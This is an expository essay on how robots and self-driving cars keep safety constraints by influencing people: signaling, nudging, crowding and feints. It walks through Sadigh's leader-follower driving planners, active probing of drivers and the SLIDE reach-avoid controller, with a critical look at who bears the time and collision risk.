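# Influencing People to Satisfy a Safety Constraint: Signaling, Nudging, Crowding and Deception by Autonomous Machines

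## Two ways for a machine to keep a safe distance from a person

Robots and self-driving vehicles that move among people work under safety constraints, which are conditions they must never break. The most familiar is a minimum distance from any person. There is usually also a task constraint, such as reaching a goal within a set time. A machine can keep its distance by changing its own path (slowing, stopping, swerving or backing up) or by getting the person to change theirs.

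Designers have mostly thought about changing the machine's path. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh describes a common assumption in the self-driving industry that humans act like moving obstacles for the car to avoid. Sadigh objects that people react. When a car edges into the next lane, the drivers there slow down, and a planner that models such reactions can use them. The machine then reaches a safe distance because of someone else's decision, and it matters whether it brought about that decision by, for example, showing the person something true or frightening them.

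### What a distance rule leaves open

The rule "never come within half a meter of a person" sets a minimum gap without specifying who must move to keep it. The mathematics that engineers use for such rules doesn't specify this either. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) write the state of an encounter as x = (x_R, x_H), which combines the robot's state and the human's. The robot is safe if x never enters the failure set, where g(x) > 0, and "live" if x reaches the target set, where l(x) ≤ 0. For the half-meter rule, g(x) can be 0.5 − d, where d is the gap in meters between robot and person. Since d depends on both positions, g falls by the same amount whether the person or the robot backs ten centimeters away from the other.

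Safety standards use the same kind of quantity. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, defines a "protective separation distance" as the shortest distance permitted between a hazardous moving part of the robot and any person there. Under the accompanying calculation, as Bricher and Müller (2025) describe it in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, the robot must maintain this distance by slowing or stopping. The required distance includes how far the person will travel while the robot reacts. Unless sensors measure the person's speed, the calculation assumes 1.6 m/s at separations above half a meter and 2.0 m/s below. A robot that takes half a second to react must therefore allow at least 0.8 m for the person's walking alone. The calculation does not shorten the distance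 to account for the possibility that the person will step back.

The specification covers only industrial robots. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two Seoul districts walking alongside commercial delivery robots on the sidewalks, and found that people, rather than the robots, consistently had to give way. The robots rarely moved first to avoid anyone. They played a car horn or a polite recording of the words in the paper's title, then waited for the path to clear. They did this only when a person was in the way, not for banners, boxes, dogs or other delivery robots. Cheon and Shin present these as partial findings in a paper mainly about fieldwork methods.

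People also don't ask for it when consulted. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* reports a 2025 online survey about a slow autonomous cart among pedestrians. Respondents who took the passenger's role chose staying behind a pedestrian significantly more often than expecting the pedestrian to clear the path. One reason, recorded eleven times, was that the cart should not rely on people getting out of the way. Preferences about an imagined ride are weak evidence of what a passenger running late would tolerate. Still, neither the survey answers nor the Seoul practice follows from a distance rule.

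### One corridor, five maneuvers

Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide must keep 0.5 m from any person. It meets someone 0.5 m wide walking toward it down the middle of a corridor 1.8 m wide, leaving (1.8 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.65 m of free floor on each side. The robot needs 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10 m, even if it runs flush against the wall. It can pass only if the person shifts 1.10 − 0.65 = 0.45 m toward the opposite wall, which leaves them 0.20 m on that side. There is a doorway just behind the robot, and the robot has a deadline for reaching the far end of the corridor.

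The robot can back into the doorway and wait. The person walks on more or less undisturbed, and the robot pays with time.

The robot can move to one wall while it is still far away, so that the person sees which side it will take. This is signaling, which means giving a person true information about what the machine will do and leaving the response to them. If the person stays in the middle, the robot can still use the doorway.

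The machine can drift ten centimeters off the center line, enough to make one side look a little roomier. This is nudging, which means influencing a person's decision through a small change in the situation that leaves every option open and makes none much harder or riskier. The drift also carries some information, so nudging is hard to separate from signaling. Engineers also use the word more loosely. Sadigh writes of a car "nudging" into a lane, and Pandya and colleagues of nudging into someone's lane to merge faster. If the driver in that lane must brake or risk a collision, carrying on has become much riskier, and the maneuver belongs under the next heading.

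A machine crowds a person when it occupies, or threatens to occupy, space so that the person would be worse off or in danger if they did not give way. The robot drives straight on until the person flattens against the wall. It satisfies its safety constraint only if it can still brake before the gap shrinks to half a meter. The person may not know that the robot can brake. Braking is the backup control here, an action that keeps everyone safe even if the person does not react as the machine predicted.

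Finally, the robot can feint. It swings toward the other side of the corridor as if to turn into a room there, the person steps across to walk around it, and the robot straightens up and drives through the space they left. This is deception, which means causing a person to hold a false belief, here about the machine's goal or next move. The false belief has to concern something like the turn-off rather than the passing side, because a person who expects the robot on the left clears the left, and a robot that then cut right would have only 0.20 m of floor.

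All five maneuvers satisfy the constraint, but ranking them by clearance alone would favor a robot that frightens a person over one that signals honestly. A person who makes room in response to an honest signal may move the necessary 0.45 m and pass the robot at 0.50 m. A frightened person who presses against the wall moves 0.65 m, which increases the recorded gap to 0.70 m.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

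Philosophers classify influence by how it acts on the person's will, and their categories do not match the list of maneuvers one to one. Rational persuasion means offering reasons. A robot attempts it when it announces that it is carrying medicine and asks for room. The spoken message in Seoul comes close because it states a reason and makes a request, while the horn does neither.

Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. In a corridor, the relevant kind is coercion by threat, which gets someone to act by leaving them no reasonable alternative. To threaten someone is to propose making them worse off unless they comply, which requires a baseline for comparison. Following the philosopher Robert Nozick, Kiener distinguishes a baseline of what normally happens from one of what morality requires. On a sidewalk where pedestrians are used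 to stepping aside for robots, stepping aside is what normally happens, but that does not mean the robot has a right to it. For machines among people, the more useful baseline is what a person is entitled to expect, such as the right of way.

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually consider objectionable, but its definition is disputed. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leaves open whether everything between persuasion and coercion counts. Rival theories define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Few people would call a ten-centimeter drift manipulation just because it is neither an argument nor a threat.

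### Influence without any design behind it

A machine influences the people near it even if its planner ignores that influence, because people watch what moves near them and adjust. Forbidding machines to influence people at all therefore fails. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 participants walked back and forth in a hallway 2 m wide while a robot came the other way, under five different control programs. Every program predicted that the person would continue at constant velocity. None contained a human response model, which predicts what a person will do given what the machine does. The researchers estimated that the robot did between 9 and 23 percent of the avoiding, depending on the program, and people did the rest. Under the program with no communicative aim, the robot's share was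 14 percent. The robot was slow, at 0.33 m/s, and the measure is based on changes of velocity, so a faster machine might have scored higher.

Standing still does not always help either. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed cleaning robots in a large European airport. In one clip, a robot halts in the path of a couple and of a mother with a child. They stop as well, unsure whether it is letting them through. After a few seconds they start around it, but the robot sets off again into the new path of the mother and child, and she pulls the child almost into a run to get past. Brown and colleagues picked their clips for being instructive, so the clips cannot show how often this happens, but this one does show that stopping is not always neutral.

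People will always infer something from a robot's motion, but that doesn't settle whether the robot may use its motion to get them to move. Some people think that if influence is unavoidable, a designer may as well choose the useful kind, and defenders of nudges in public policy have argued similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump one another, but that does not permit a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just as it closes.

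### The robot that always yields

Suppose the designer accepts incidental effects but programs the robot never to count on anyone giving way. In the corridor, it backs into the doorway whenever someone comes the other way. If the corridor is 30 m long and the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, an uninterrupted trip takes a minute. If someone enters from the far end every 40 seconds, the robot never reaches the other end.

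Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes it as a basic obstacle for classical motion planning. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless maneuvers. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument that better forecasting does not solve the problem, because even perfect knowledge of each person's path leaves the robot frozen if its planner has no model of cooperation. In the corridor, for example, a robot that correctly predicts that the person will keep to the middle still has only 0.65 m of the 1.10 m it needs.

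A robot can perform poorly in a crowd well before it freezes. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one experiment in which performance fell by a factor of three between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square meter, and another in which literal freezing began only at 0.55. A density of 0.2 is fairly sparse, about one person every 2.8 m in a corridor 1.8 m wide. *Frozone* (2020) steers robots away from spots where they are likely to freeze. It aims to reduce freezing in moderately dense crowds without assuming that people will cooperate, but concedes that above a certain density freezing is hard to avoid entirely without that assumption. Other work tries to get people to cooperate. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, asked whether an algorithm could encourage people to cooperate with a robot, and *L2B* (2020) lets the robot address pedestrians to clear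 a path.

A machine that yields to people loses less when it has other ways to complete its task. Pandya and colleagues simulated a robot arm and a human arm reaching for objects on the same table. A controller that treated the human as a worst-case adversary still finished 97 percent of its trials, because the robot could complete its task by reaching any of four objects. The machine in the corridor has no such alternative, since it must reach the far end.

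### Whose benefit

A robot rolling down a ramp with a load too heavy to stop in time should sound its horn to protect the person. In the corridor, the brakes work and the doorway is free, so the person is safe whether or not they move, and getting them to shift 0.45 m saves the robot a wait. One way to tell such cases apart is to remove the task constraint and ask whether the machine would still try to influence the person. Without that constraint, the robot on the ramp would still sound its horn, but the robot in the corridor would not crowd the person.

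Research papers often don't distinguish between influencing people for safety and influencing them for efficiency. Sadigh reports that planning for influence made cars more assertive and more efficient, and in many settings safer. The tabletop simulation measured speed and safety separately. A controller that predicted the human's behavior without considering the robot's own plan took 2.5 seconds on average and collided in 1.5 percent of 1,000 trials. The controller that used its influence took 1.9 seconds and collided in 1.9 percent. The difference between 15 and 19 collisions is well within chance, so using influence saved 0.6 seconds but didn't measurably change safety.

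Signaling can benefit both the person and the machine. In the hallway experiment of Goyal and colleagues, the robot and the walker were on course to pass at a comfortable distance 1.63 seconds before their closest approach under the program that showed most clearly which side the robot would take, compared with 0.28 seconds under the program that showed nothing. Walkers gain as much from that extra time as the robot does. The robot's delay can also affect a third person. If it is carrying blood to an operating room, a patient is waiting for that blood, and removing the robot's deadline ignores the patient's interest.

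## How a driving planner comes to steer other drivers

Suppose a self-driving car has to merge into a lane where a human driver is coming up from behind. If its planner forecasts the driver's path and treats that forecast as fixed, the car waits and merges behind. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that makes a separate forecast of the driver for each plan the car could follow. In an example on their poster for the paper, the car merges in front, without being explicitly programmed to cut in, because the planner forecasts that the driver will brake if it does.

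### Learning what a driver cares about

The planner first needs a human response model. Sadigh and colleagues assume that drivers act, more or less, to maximize a reward, which is a number that scores a stretch of driving by the driver's own standards. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation that covers this work at length, writes the reward at one moment as

r_H = w · φ(x, u_R, u_H)

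Here x is the state of the road (the position, heading and speed of both cars), u_R is the robot car's steering and acceleration, and u_H is the human driver's. φ is a list of features: closeness to the edge of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. The weights w set how much each feature counts.

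The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain recorded behavior. People are not perfectly consistent, so the method assumes only that higher-scoring driving is more likely. The probability of a stretch of driving is proportional to exp(R_H), where R_H is the sum of r_H over the stretch, so a path that scores one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. The method picks the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. Sadigh recorded one person driving in a simulator among automated cars on fixed routes, so the planner models human drivers with a few weights fitted to that person's habits.

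### The nested optimization

From here on, u_R and u_H stand for whole plans that cover the next N time steps, and R_R is the car's own reward added up over those steps. The driver's predicted reply to a plan u_R is

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

and the car's choice is

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

"Argmax" means the option with the highest score. The first line holds the car's plan fixed and finds the response that is best for the driver. The second line compares the car's plans, each paired with the driver's response, and picks the one that scores highest for the car. The planner therefore has to solve the driver's problem again for every plan it considers. The car then carries out only the first step of the chosen plan, observes the road again and repeats the calculation.

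Game theorists call this a Stackelberg or leader-follower game, in which the leader moves first, knowing that the follower will then choose its own best response. Sadigh started from a more even game, in which the car and the driver each have a reward the other cannot see and each may try to influence the other. This was unworkable because Sadigh knew of no method that solves the game when steering and acceleration vary continuously, and the game can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them. People also don't solve games in everyday tasks, so the solution would have predicted drivers poorly. Making the driver a follower removes all three problems, but it assumes that drivers adapt to the car and never try to make the car adapt to them.

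### A driver as part of the machinery

Engineers call a system underactuated when it has moving parts that no motor drives directly. The operator of a crane moves the trolley, and the load swings underneath it. A good operator uses the swing to bring the load where it should go. Sadigh and colleagues treat the road in the same way. The autonomous car directly controls its own steering and acceleration, and through them it indirectly controls those of a human driver. Physics connects the trolley to the load, while the car affects the driver through the driver's own preferences. When the car changes the situation, the driver does something different to pursue what they care about.

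The calculus shows exactly where the influence enters. To improve a plan, the planner asks how its reward changes when the plan changes a little:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect of the car's own movement. The second is the effect that runs through the driver, and a planner that treats people as moving obstacles leaves it out. Its last factor, the driver's sensitivity to the car, looks hard to compute because u_H* is itself the answer to an optimization. But at the driver's best reply the slope of R_H is zero, and when the car's plan shifts, the reply must shift by just enough to keep the slope at zero. That gives

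∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ [∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R]

and the planner can run in close to real time.

A simple example with one number for each party shows the effect. Let u_R be how many meters the car moves toward the next lane, and u_H the driver's change of speed in m/s. The driver dislikes changing speed and dislikes a tight gap, so let R_H = −u_H² − (u_H + 4u_R)². The driver's best reply is u_H* = −2u_R, which means slowing by 2 m/s for every meter the car moves. The car's reward falls when it leaves its lane and rises when the driver slows, because that opens a gap, so let R_R = −u_R² − u_H. A planner that treats u_H as fixed chooses u_R = 0 and keeps the car in its lane. A planner that accounts for the driver's reply maximizes −u_R² + 2u_R, so it moves the car one meter over and slows the driver by 2 m/s. Both planners have the same reward and differ only in whether they include the second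 term of the derivative.

In this example, the car's score rises from 0 to 1 while the driver's falls from 0 to −8. R_R does not include the driver's loss. The planner uses the driver's preferences only to predict what the driver will do. A designer can change that, and *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), a later paper on the same kind of game, mentions the option of penalizing the car for making others maneuver abruptly.

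 In the toy case, a penalty of u_H²/4 would halve the car's move to 0.5 m and the driver's slowing to 1 m/s.

### Three maneuvers that nobody wrote

Sadigh and colleagues describe three behaviors that came out of the optimization. The autonomous car merges in front of a human driver, who slows down. It straddles two lanes of a three-lane road, and the driver behind moves into the third. At an intersection where both cars have stopped, it backs up slightly, and the human driver goes first. The program contained no hand-written signals or model of communication.

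In the experiments, Sadigh added the desired effect to the car's reward, such as a penalty on the square of the driver's speed or a bonus for the driver's position to the left or right. The planner was free to produce that effect in any way, so the emergent part was mostly the method. The merge is more telling because the car also cuts in when its reward covers only its own progress. A designer who asks only for a quick, collision-free trip can therefore get a car that makes other drivers brake.

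The three maneuvers also influence the driver in different ways. Merging so close that the driver must brake is crowding. Straddling two lanes slows a driver who stays behind but leaves a free lane. Backing up gives the driver room and shows them that they have it. The two equations don't distinguish between these kinds of influence, and the planner picks whichever maneuver scores highest.

### Ten drivers in a simulator

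Sadigh recruited ten drivers (two women and eight men), each with at least two years of experience, to test whether real people respond as the model predicts. They used a steering wheel and pedals and saw the road from above. In each of the three scenarios, they met a car rewarded only for avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed, and a car also rewarded for the target effect.

All three effects appeared. The drivers' squared speed was lower when the car aimed to slow them (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). They moved further left or right according to the car's target (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001), and more of them went first at the intersection when the car aimed to make them do so (p < 0.0001). Their behavior changed in the predicted direction but did not match that of the simulated ideal driver.

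The tiny p-values are strong evidence about those ten drivers and weaker evidence about drivers at large. The second number in each bracket reflects the amount of data behind the test, and it is far above ten because each driver supplied many measurements. The drivers were also in a simulator, where they risked no injury by refusing to brake. People can be expected to brake when a car pulls in front of them, so the new finding was that a planner could discover this from a learned reward and use it on people other than the one who had supplied the training data.

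### What the planner takes for granted

The model assumes that the other driver responds optimally according to the learned reward. Sadigh acknowledges that more aggressive drivers would not brake for a merging car. This error matters more than an ordinary bad forecast because avoiding collisions is not a safety constraint for this car, but one term in a reward that the planner weighs against speed. If the model wrongly predicts braking, the predicted future contains no near-collision, so the planner doesn't apply the penalty that should have ruled out the merge. Suppose the car pulls in 10 m ahead of someone driving 3 m/s faster. If that person is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, the gap closes in 3.3 seconds. Replanning helps, since the car soon detects that the driver has not slowed, but by then it needs room to move away.

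Sadigh later tested this weakness by searching for human driving that stays within a set distance of the learned model but still leads to a crash, and found some in a driving example. Guaranteeing safety against every such response requires a different kind of calculation, called a reach-avoid game.

The driver also has to know the car's plan, but a real driver sees only what the car has done so far and guesses the rest. Sadigh's equations start with such a guess and then set it equal to the true plan, on the grounds that people can extrapolate well enough over a short horizon. Within the model, therefore, nobody can be wrong about where the car is going, and the car gains nothing from a feint. A real driver who sees a car roll backward at an intersection may mistake the movement for a fault and stay where they are.

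The model also assumes that followers don't bargain, so it can't represent a driver who speeds up to keep the car out and make it change its plan. Sadigh says the model would certainly not work well in adversarial settings. Repeated encounters could create such settings, because a driver who learns that the car backs off whenever they hold their speed has a reason to hold it.

Finally, the planner plans only a short way ahead and considers only one driver. If that driver brakes and forces a second driver behind them to brake too, the planner applies no penalty. Sadigh calls the restriction to a single driver an even bigger limitation than the simple simulator.

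### Testing drivers to find out who they are

One way to deal with drivers who differ is to learn about each of them on the road. Sadigh's second planner keeps a probability for each of several driver types and updates it according to how well each type explains what the driver just did. Its reward includes a bonus for reducing uncertainty:

λ(H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1})) + r_R

H(b) is the entropy of the car's beliefs, which is high when the types look equally likely and low when one stands out. λ sets the weight on information relative to progress. Since different types react differently to pressure, the planner can earn the bonus by pressuring the driver. The car edges into the driver's lane, brakes in front of them or creeps into an intersection, and the reaction shows whether they are paying attention.

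Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove against this planner, sometimes attentively and sometimes while playing a game on a phone. Across all conditions, the car's average estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Active probing separated the two groups better than watching did. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) brought both planners together and reported that probing also improved efficiency.

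The probe is dangerous because it detects distracted drivers by their failure to react. The car usually retreated when the other driver did not react, but Sadigh reports that the original balance between safety and progress was not good enough. The car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle, and there were collisions in the simulator.

Probing can also help the other driver. When the car was unsure whether a driver wanted to merge into its lane, it slowed and shifted away to see what they would do. In simulation, the driver completed the merge sooner, although the car was not rewarded for helping.

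In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) had an automated car estimate a driver's desired speed and use the estimate to decide whether to make the driver change lanes. Their simulated driver wanted to travel at 25 m/s but was following the automated car, which started at 20 m/s. When the car only watched, its best estimate after 50 seconds was 19.86 m/s, because it was holding the driver back. When it alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing, its estimate reached 23.56 m/s. This exceeded the 23 m/s cutoff, so the car slowed down to block the driver, who changed to the inner lane and ended up about 20 percent faster.

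This driver benefits from the push. Wang and colleagues argue that signals alone would not work, because many drivers stay in their lane unless something blocks them. Their simulation doesn't test that claim, since its simulated driver follows a standard car-following formula and cannot respond to signals. In their second scenario, the same method opens space instead of closing it. Both cars are in a lane that is about to end. The automated car merges first, then slows to leave a gap of the size the other driver prefers.

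### Moving drivers for the sake of traffic

In Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, the beneficiary is traffic as a whole. Automated cars can follow one another closely, but only if they are next to each other. Let L be the length of a car, h the normal gap, h̄ the short gap between two automated cars, and α the share of cars that are automated. If the cars arrive in random order, both the follower and the car ahead are automated with probability α², so each vehicle takes up on average

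L + h − α²(h − h̄)

If all the automated cars line up together, α replaces α². With cars 4 m long, gaps of 30 m and 11 m, and half the cars automated, the average space per car falls from 29.25 m to 24.5 m, so a kilometer of lane holds about 41 cars instead of 34. Lazar and colleagues show that the gain cannot exceed about 20 percent for these gaps. They add that 20 percent more capacity could halve the delay from congestion, because in a common traffic formula, delay grows with the fourth power of the ratio of traffic to capacity.

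To get there, the automated cars first sort themselves into lanes, relying on the drivers behind to slow and let them in. Then they move human drivers out of the lanes meant only for automated cars. Each automated car in such a lane checks whether a human driver is behind it and, if so, slows down until the driver moves to the right. Each car uses the leader-follower planner for this, planning five steps ahead and modeling only one driver. Lazar and colleagues write that optimizing the car's reward "can implicitly manipulate" what the driver does, though whether a planner without intentions can manipulate anyone is a philosophical question.

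In a simulation of 20 cars on a two-lane road, the capacity mostly landed between that of the random arrangement and that of the ideal one. The simulated human drivers maximized the same kind of reward that the planner attributed to them, which made this the most favorable test possible. The test leaves out drivers who get angry at being slowed down for no visible reason. It also doesn't address whether it is fair to delay the drivers behind the slowing cars for a benefit that everyone on the road shares.

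A planner can also influence drivers just by routing cars, without any maneuver. In an overview of this research, Sadigh describes a planner that chooses routes for a fleet of automated cars while human drivers pick whichever route is quickest. Where the planner sends its cars changes the travel times, and so changes which routes people take.

### Getting people to reveal their goals

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, took probing from the highway to a kitchen and a game of hide-and-seek. Their robot has a list of goals the person might have and, for each goal, a set of ways the person might pursue it. It looks for situations in which different goals call for different next actions, which Ghose and colleagues name critical decision points. The score of a situation s is

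M(s) = Σ D(π_i, π_j), summed over all pairs of goals i and j

where π_i gives the probabilities of the person's next actions under goal i, and D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. If every goal calls for the same next action, M is zero and watching teaches the robot nothing. The robot plans several moves ahead for situations with a high score, while still trying to make progress on the task.

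In the kitchen, the person knows which of 30 meals they are making and the robot does not. Salad and stew share many ingredients. The robot fetches the shared ones but puts nothing into the bowl or the pan. This uses up the actions that would not reveal the goal, until the person's only useful action is to put the kale in the bowl or the pan. In simulation, the meals took 18.7 steps on average when nothing went wrong, and this robot added 0.70 steps. A version of Sadigh's information-gathering planner added 7.02 steps, because it often took very specific actions that turned out useless for the meal.

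In hide-and-seek, the robot uses the same idea against the person. It comes into view so that the hider flees toward a critical decision point, then moves out of sight. The hider, seeing no pursuer, returns to the original route, revealing it to the robot. In trials with physical robots, the seeker needed about 27 time steps to catch the hider. A seeker that only closed the distance took 24 steps longer, and one that searched at random took 39 steps longer.

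These tests covered only cooperative behavior. The simulated cooks followed scripted recipes, the simulated hiders followed learned routes, and one of the researchers played the human in the trials with physical robots. The method also assumes that the person's goal is on the robot's list of possible goals and doesn't change. It doesn't cover someone who changes their mind halfway through making the salad, or who notices what the robot is doing and delays the step that would reveal their goal.

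## Safety guarantees that count on the person giving way

The 2016 driving planner weighs the risk of a collision against speed. For a stronger guarantee, engineers build safety controllers that assume a person will be as obstructive as possible. Such a controller never needs anyone to give way, but it often gets stuck in tight spaces. Pandya and colleagues relaxed this assumption with SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), a controller that guards only against what a person is likely to do in response to the robot's plan. The robot can then satisfy its safety constraint by relying on someone else to move.

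### The reach-avoid game

In a reach-avoid game, the robot tries to reach a target without ever entering a failure state, and an imagined human does everything possible to prevent it. As before, g(x) > 0 means failure and l(x) ≤ 0 means that the robot has reached its target. The value of a state x is

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over u_R of max over u_H of V(x⁺) } }

Here u_R and u_H are single actions of the robot and the human, and x⁺ is the state one time step later.

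The equation is easiest to read from the inside out. For each action the robot could take, the human picks the reply that leaves the robot worst off (max over u_H). The robot then picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad (min over u_R). The human chooses already knowing the robot's action, which makes the imagined opponent stronger than any real pedestrian. The minimum with l(x) means that a robot already at its target has won, whatever happens later. The outer maximum with g(x) means that nothing later can make up for a failure now.

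If V(x) ≤ 0, the robot can reach its target safely whatever the human does. Otherwise it has no such guarantee, because it might collide or never arrive. V appears on both sides of the equation, so solving the game means finding a function that satisfies it at every state at once.

In the corridor, the robot runs flush along one wall and the person moves s meters toward the other. When they are side by side, the gap between them is 0.05 + s, so g = 0.5 − (0.05 + s) = 0.45 − s. A worst-case pedestrian stays in the middle (s = 0), which gives g = 0.45, or steps toward the robot, which makes g larger. No plan gets the robot past safely, so V is positive. The robot can still keep its distance by backing into the doorway, but it has no guarantee of reaching the far end.

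### Planning only for likely reactions

SLIDE keeps the game but shrinks the set of actions the imagined human can take. It starts from conditional behavior prediction, a kind of human response model. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes the query as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" In SLIDE, the predictor takes the robot's planned path for the next two seconds and returns several courses of action the human might take over the next second, each with a probability.

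SLIDE then drops any course of action with a probability below ε and, within the remaining ones, any sequence of movements with a likelihood below δ. The smallest and largest remaining actions become the bounds on what the imagined human may do. The guarantee therefore depends on the real person's next action falling inside those bounds, an assumption that Pandya and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. They took the idea from *Deception Game* (2023), where the threshold reflects how confident the designers are in the robot's predictions.

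A maximum over a smaller set can't be higher, so V falls or stays the same, and more states can count as safe. Suppose the corridor robot moves to the wall early, and the person is predicted to step 0.45 to 0.65 m aside. The worst case in that range is s = 0.45 m, which gives g = 0, so the pass counts as safe. If the range starts at 0.40 m instead, g = 0.05 and the pass is forbidden again. The floor, the robot and the half-meter rule are the same in both cases, and only the forecast of the person's step differs, by 5 cm.

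The forecast changes as the person moves, so SLIDE includes the robot's beliefs in the state, along with the positions. If the person keeps to the middle, the forecast should start to shift toward that behavior, and the robot must still have a safe action available when it does. Pandya and colleagues want the robot to use as much influence as it can, but only while it has such an action to fall back on.

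Knowing the robot's plan narrowed the bounds considerably. They were about 8 wide on average, compared with 12.5 for a predictor that ignored the plan, on a scale where the full range of possible actions is 20. Around the moments when the simulated human changed its goal, the widths were 12.8 with the plan and 13.7 without it. The plan therefore narrowed the bounds much less when the robot was influencing the human than when the human was keeping to the same goal.

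The full state has 39 dimensions, too many for an exact solution, so Pandya and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate V, along with one network that plays the robot and another that plays the human. Training took 61 hours. The guarantee holds only when the game is solved exactly. A robot using a trained approximation can still collide, even one trained against a worst-case human. Pandya and colleagues suggest checking the learned function afterward for stronger assurances.

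### A thousand reaches across a table

The test was the tabletop simulation of a robot arm and a human arm, with two mugs and two bottles. Neither the robot nor the simulated human had access to the other's goal. The simulated human estimated the robot's goal by watching it move. If the most likely goal had a probability above 0.3 and was the same kind of object as the human's own goal, the human switched to the object it rated as the robot's least likely goal. Pandya and colleagues thus programmed the human to give way, and they trained the predictor on data from the same program.

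They ran 1,000 trials with each controller, then 1,000 more with SLIDE against each of two humans that broke the rule.

| Controller | Simulated human | Collisions | Robot reached an object | Robot's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Gives way | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| SLIDE | Gives way | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
| SLIDE | Never changes goal | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
| SLIDE | Heads for the robot's object | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

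The gain of 0.7 seconds is about ten times its standard error, so it is real. The half-point gap in collisions is not distinguishable from chance. Treating the two sets of trials as independent, its standard error is

√(0.014 × 0.986/1000 + 0.019 × 0.981/1000) ≈ 0.0057

or about 0.6 points. But that doesn't show that the two controllers are equally safe. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 points in SLIDE's favor to 1.6 points against it, so SLIDE could cause twice as many collisions. If the true gap were half a point, it would take about 10,000 trials per controller to detect it reliably. Pandya (2025), in *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, a dissertation that includes this work, concludes that reasoning about influence can make interactions more efficient without sacrificing safety. The efficiency is well supported, but 1,000 trials are too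 few to establish the part about safety.

SLIDE did no worse with the human that never changed its goal. In one run, SLIDE first moved to make the human switch to the red bottle. When the human didn't switch, SLIDE backed off within a few time steps and took the blue one. Pandya and colleagues suggest that the thresholds help here because the bounds cover several possible reactions, not just the most likely one. The training data also contained many moments when the human kept its goal, so this behavior was not very different from what the predictor was trained on.

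The human that headed for the robot's object doubled the collision rate to 3.8 percent. The increase of 1.9 points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Pandya and colleagues call this human adversarial, but real people do something similar without hostility, as when two walkers keep stepping to the same side to let each other pass. They tested only SLIDE against this human, not the worst-case controller, so the results don't show how much of the 3.8 percent comes from relying on a prediction and how much from a harder opponent.

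### Whose time, whose risk

The 0.7 seconds includes only the robot's time, because a trial's completion time is how long the robot takes to reach an object. The results do not include the human's time. In the run that Pandya and colleagues illustrate, the human is reaching for the blue bottle when the robot goes for it too. After 1.2 seconds, the human gives up the bottle and turns to the yellow mug, and the run counts as a success.

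*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) also defines influence one-sidedly, as a robot shifting people's behavior in a way that helps the robot complete its task. It warns that uncontrolled influence will harm the people nearby. *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023), an earlier paper from Pandya's group, separately estimates the goal a person had before taking the robot into account and the goal they choose after doing so. Recording how often the two differ could help show a robot's operator how often people gave something up.

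The risk of a wrong prediction also falls unevenly on people. Suppose the corridor predictor gives a person a 96 percent chance of stepping aside and a 4 percent chance of keeping to the middle, and the designers have set ε at 5 percent. The controller then plans as if nobody keeps to the middle. If the robot meets 500 people a day, about 20 of them will keep to the middle, and the guarantee won't cover them.

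Those 20 are unlikely to be a random sample. A blind person may not know which wall the robot has moved to, a deaf person won't hear its motor, and someone in a wheelchair can't sidestep 0.45 m without turning first. A blind employee who uses the corridor twice a day may fall outside the guarantee each time, while most colleagues never do. Watching the person only partly helps. SLIDE's predictor uses one second of past movement, the objects on the table and the robot's plan, but has no input for whether the human has noticed the robot. Someone walking down the middle of a corridor moves the same way whether they are about to step aside or are unaware of the robot.

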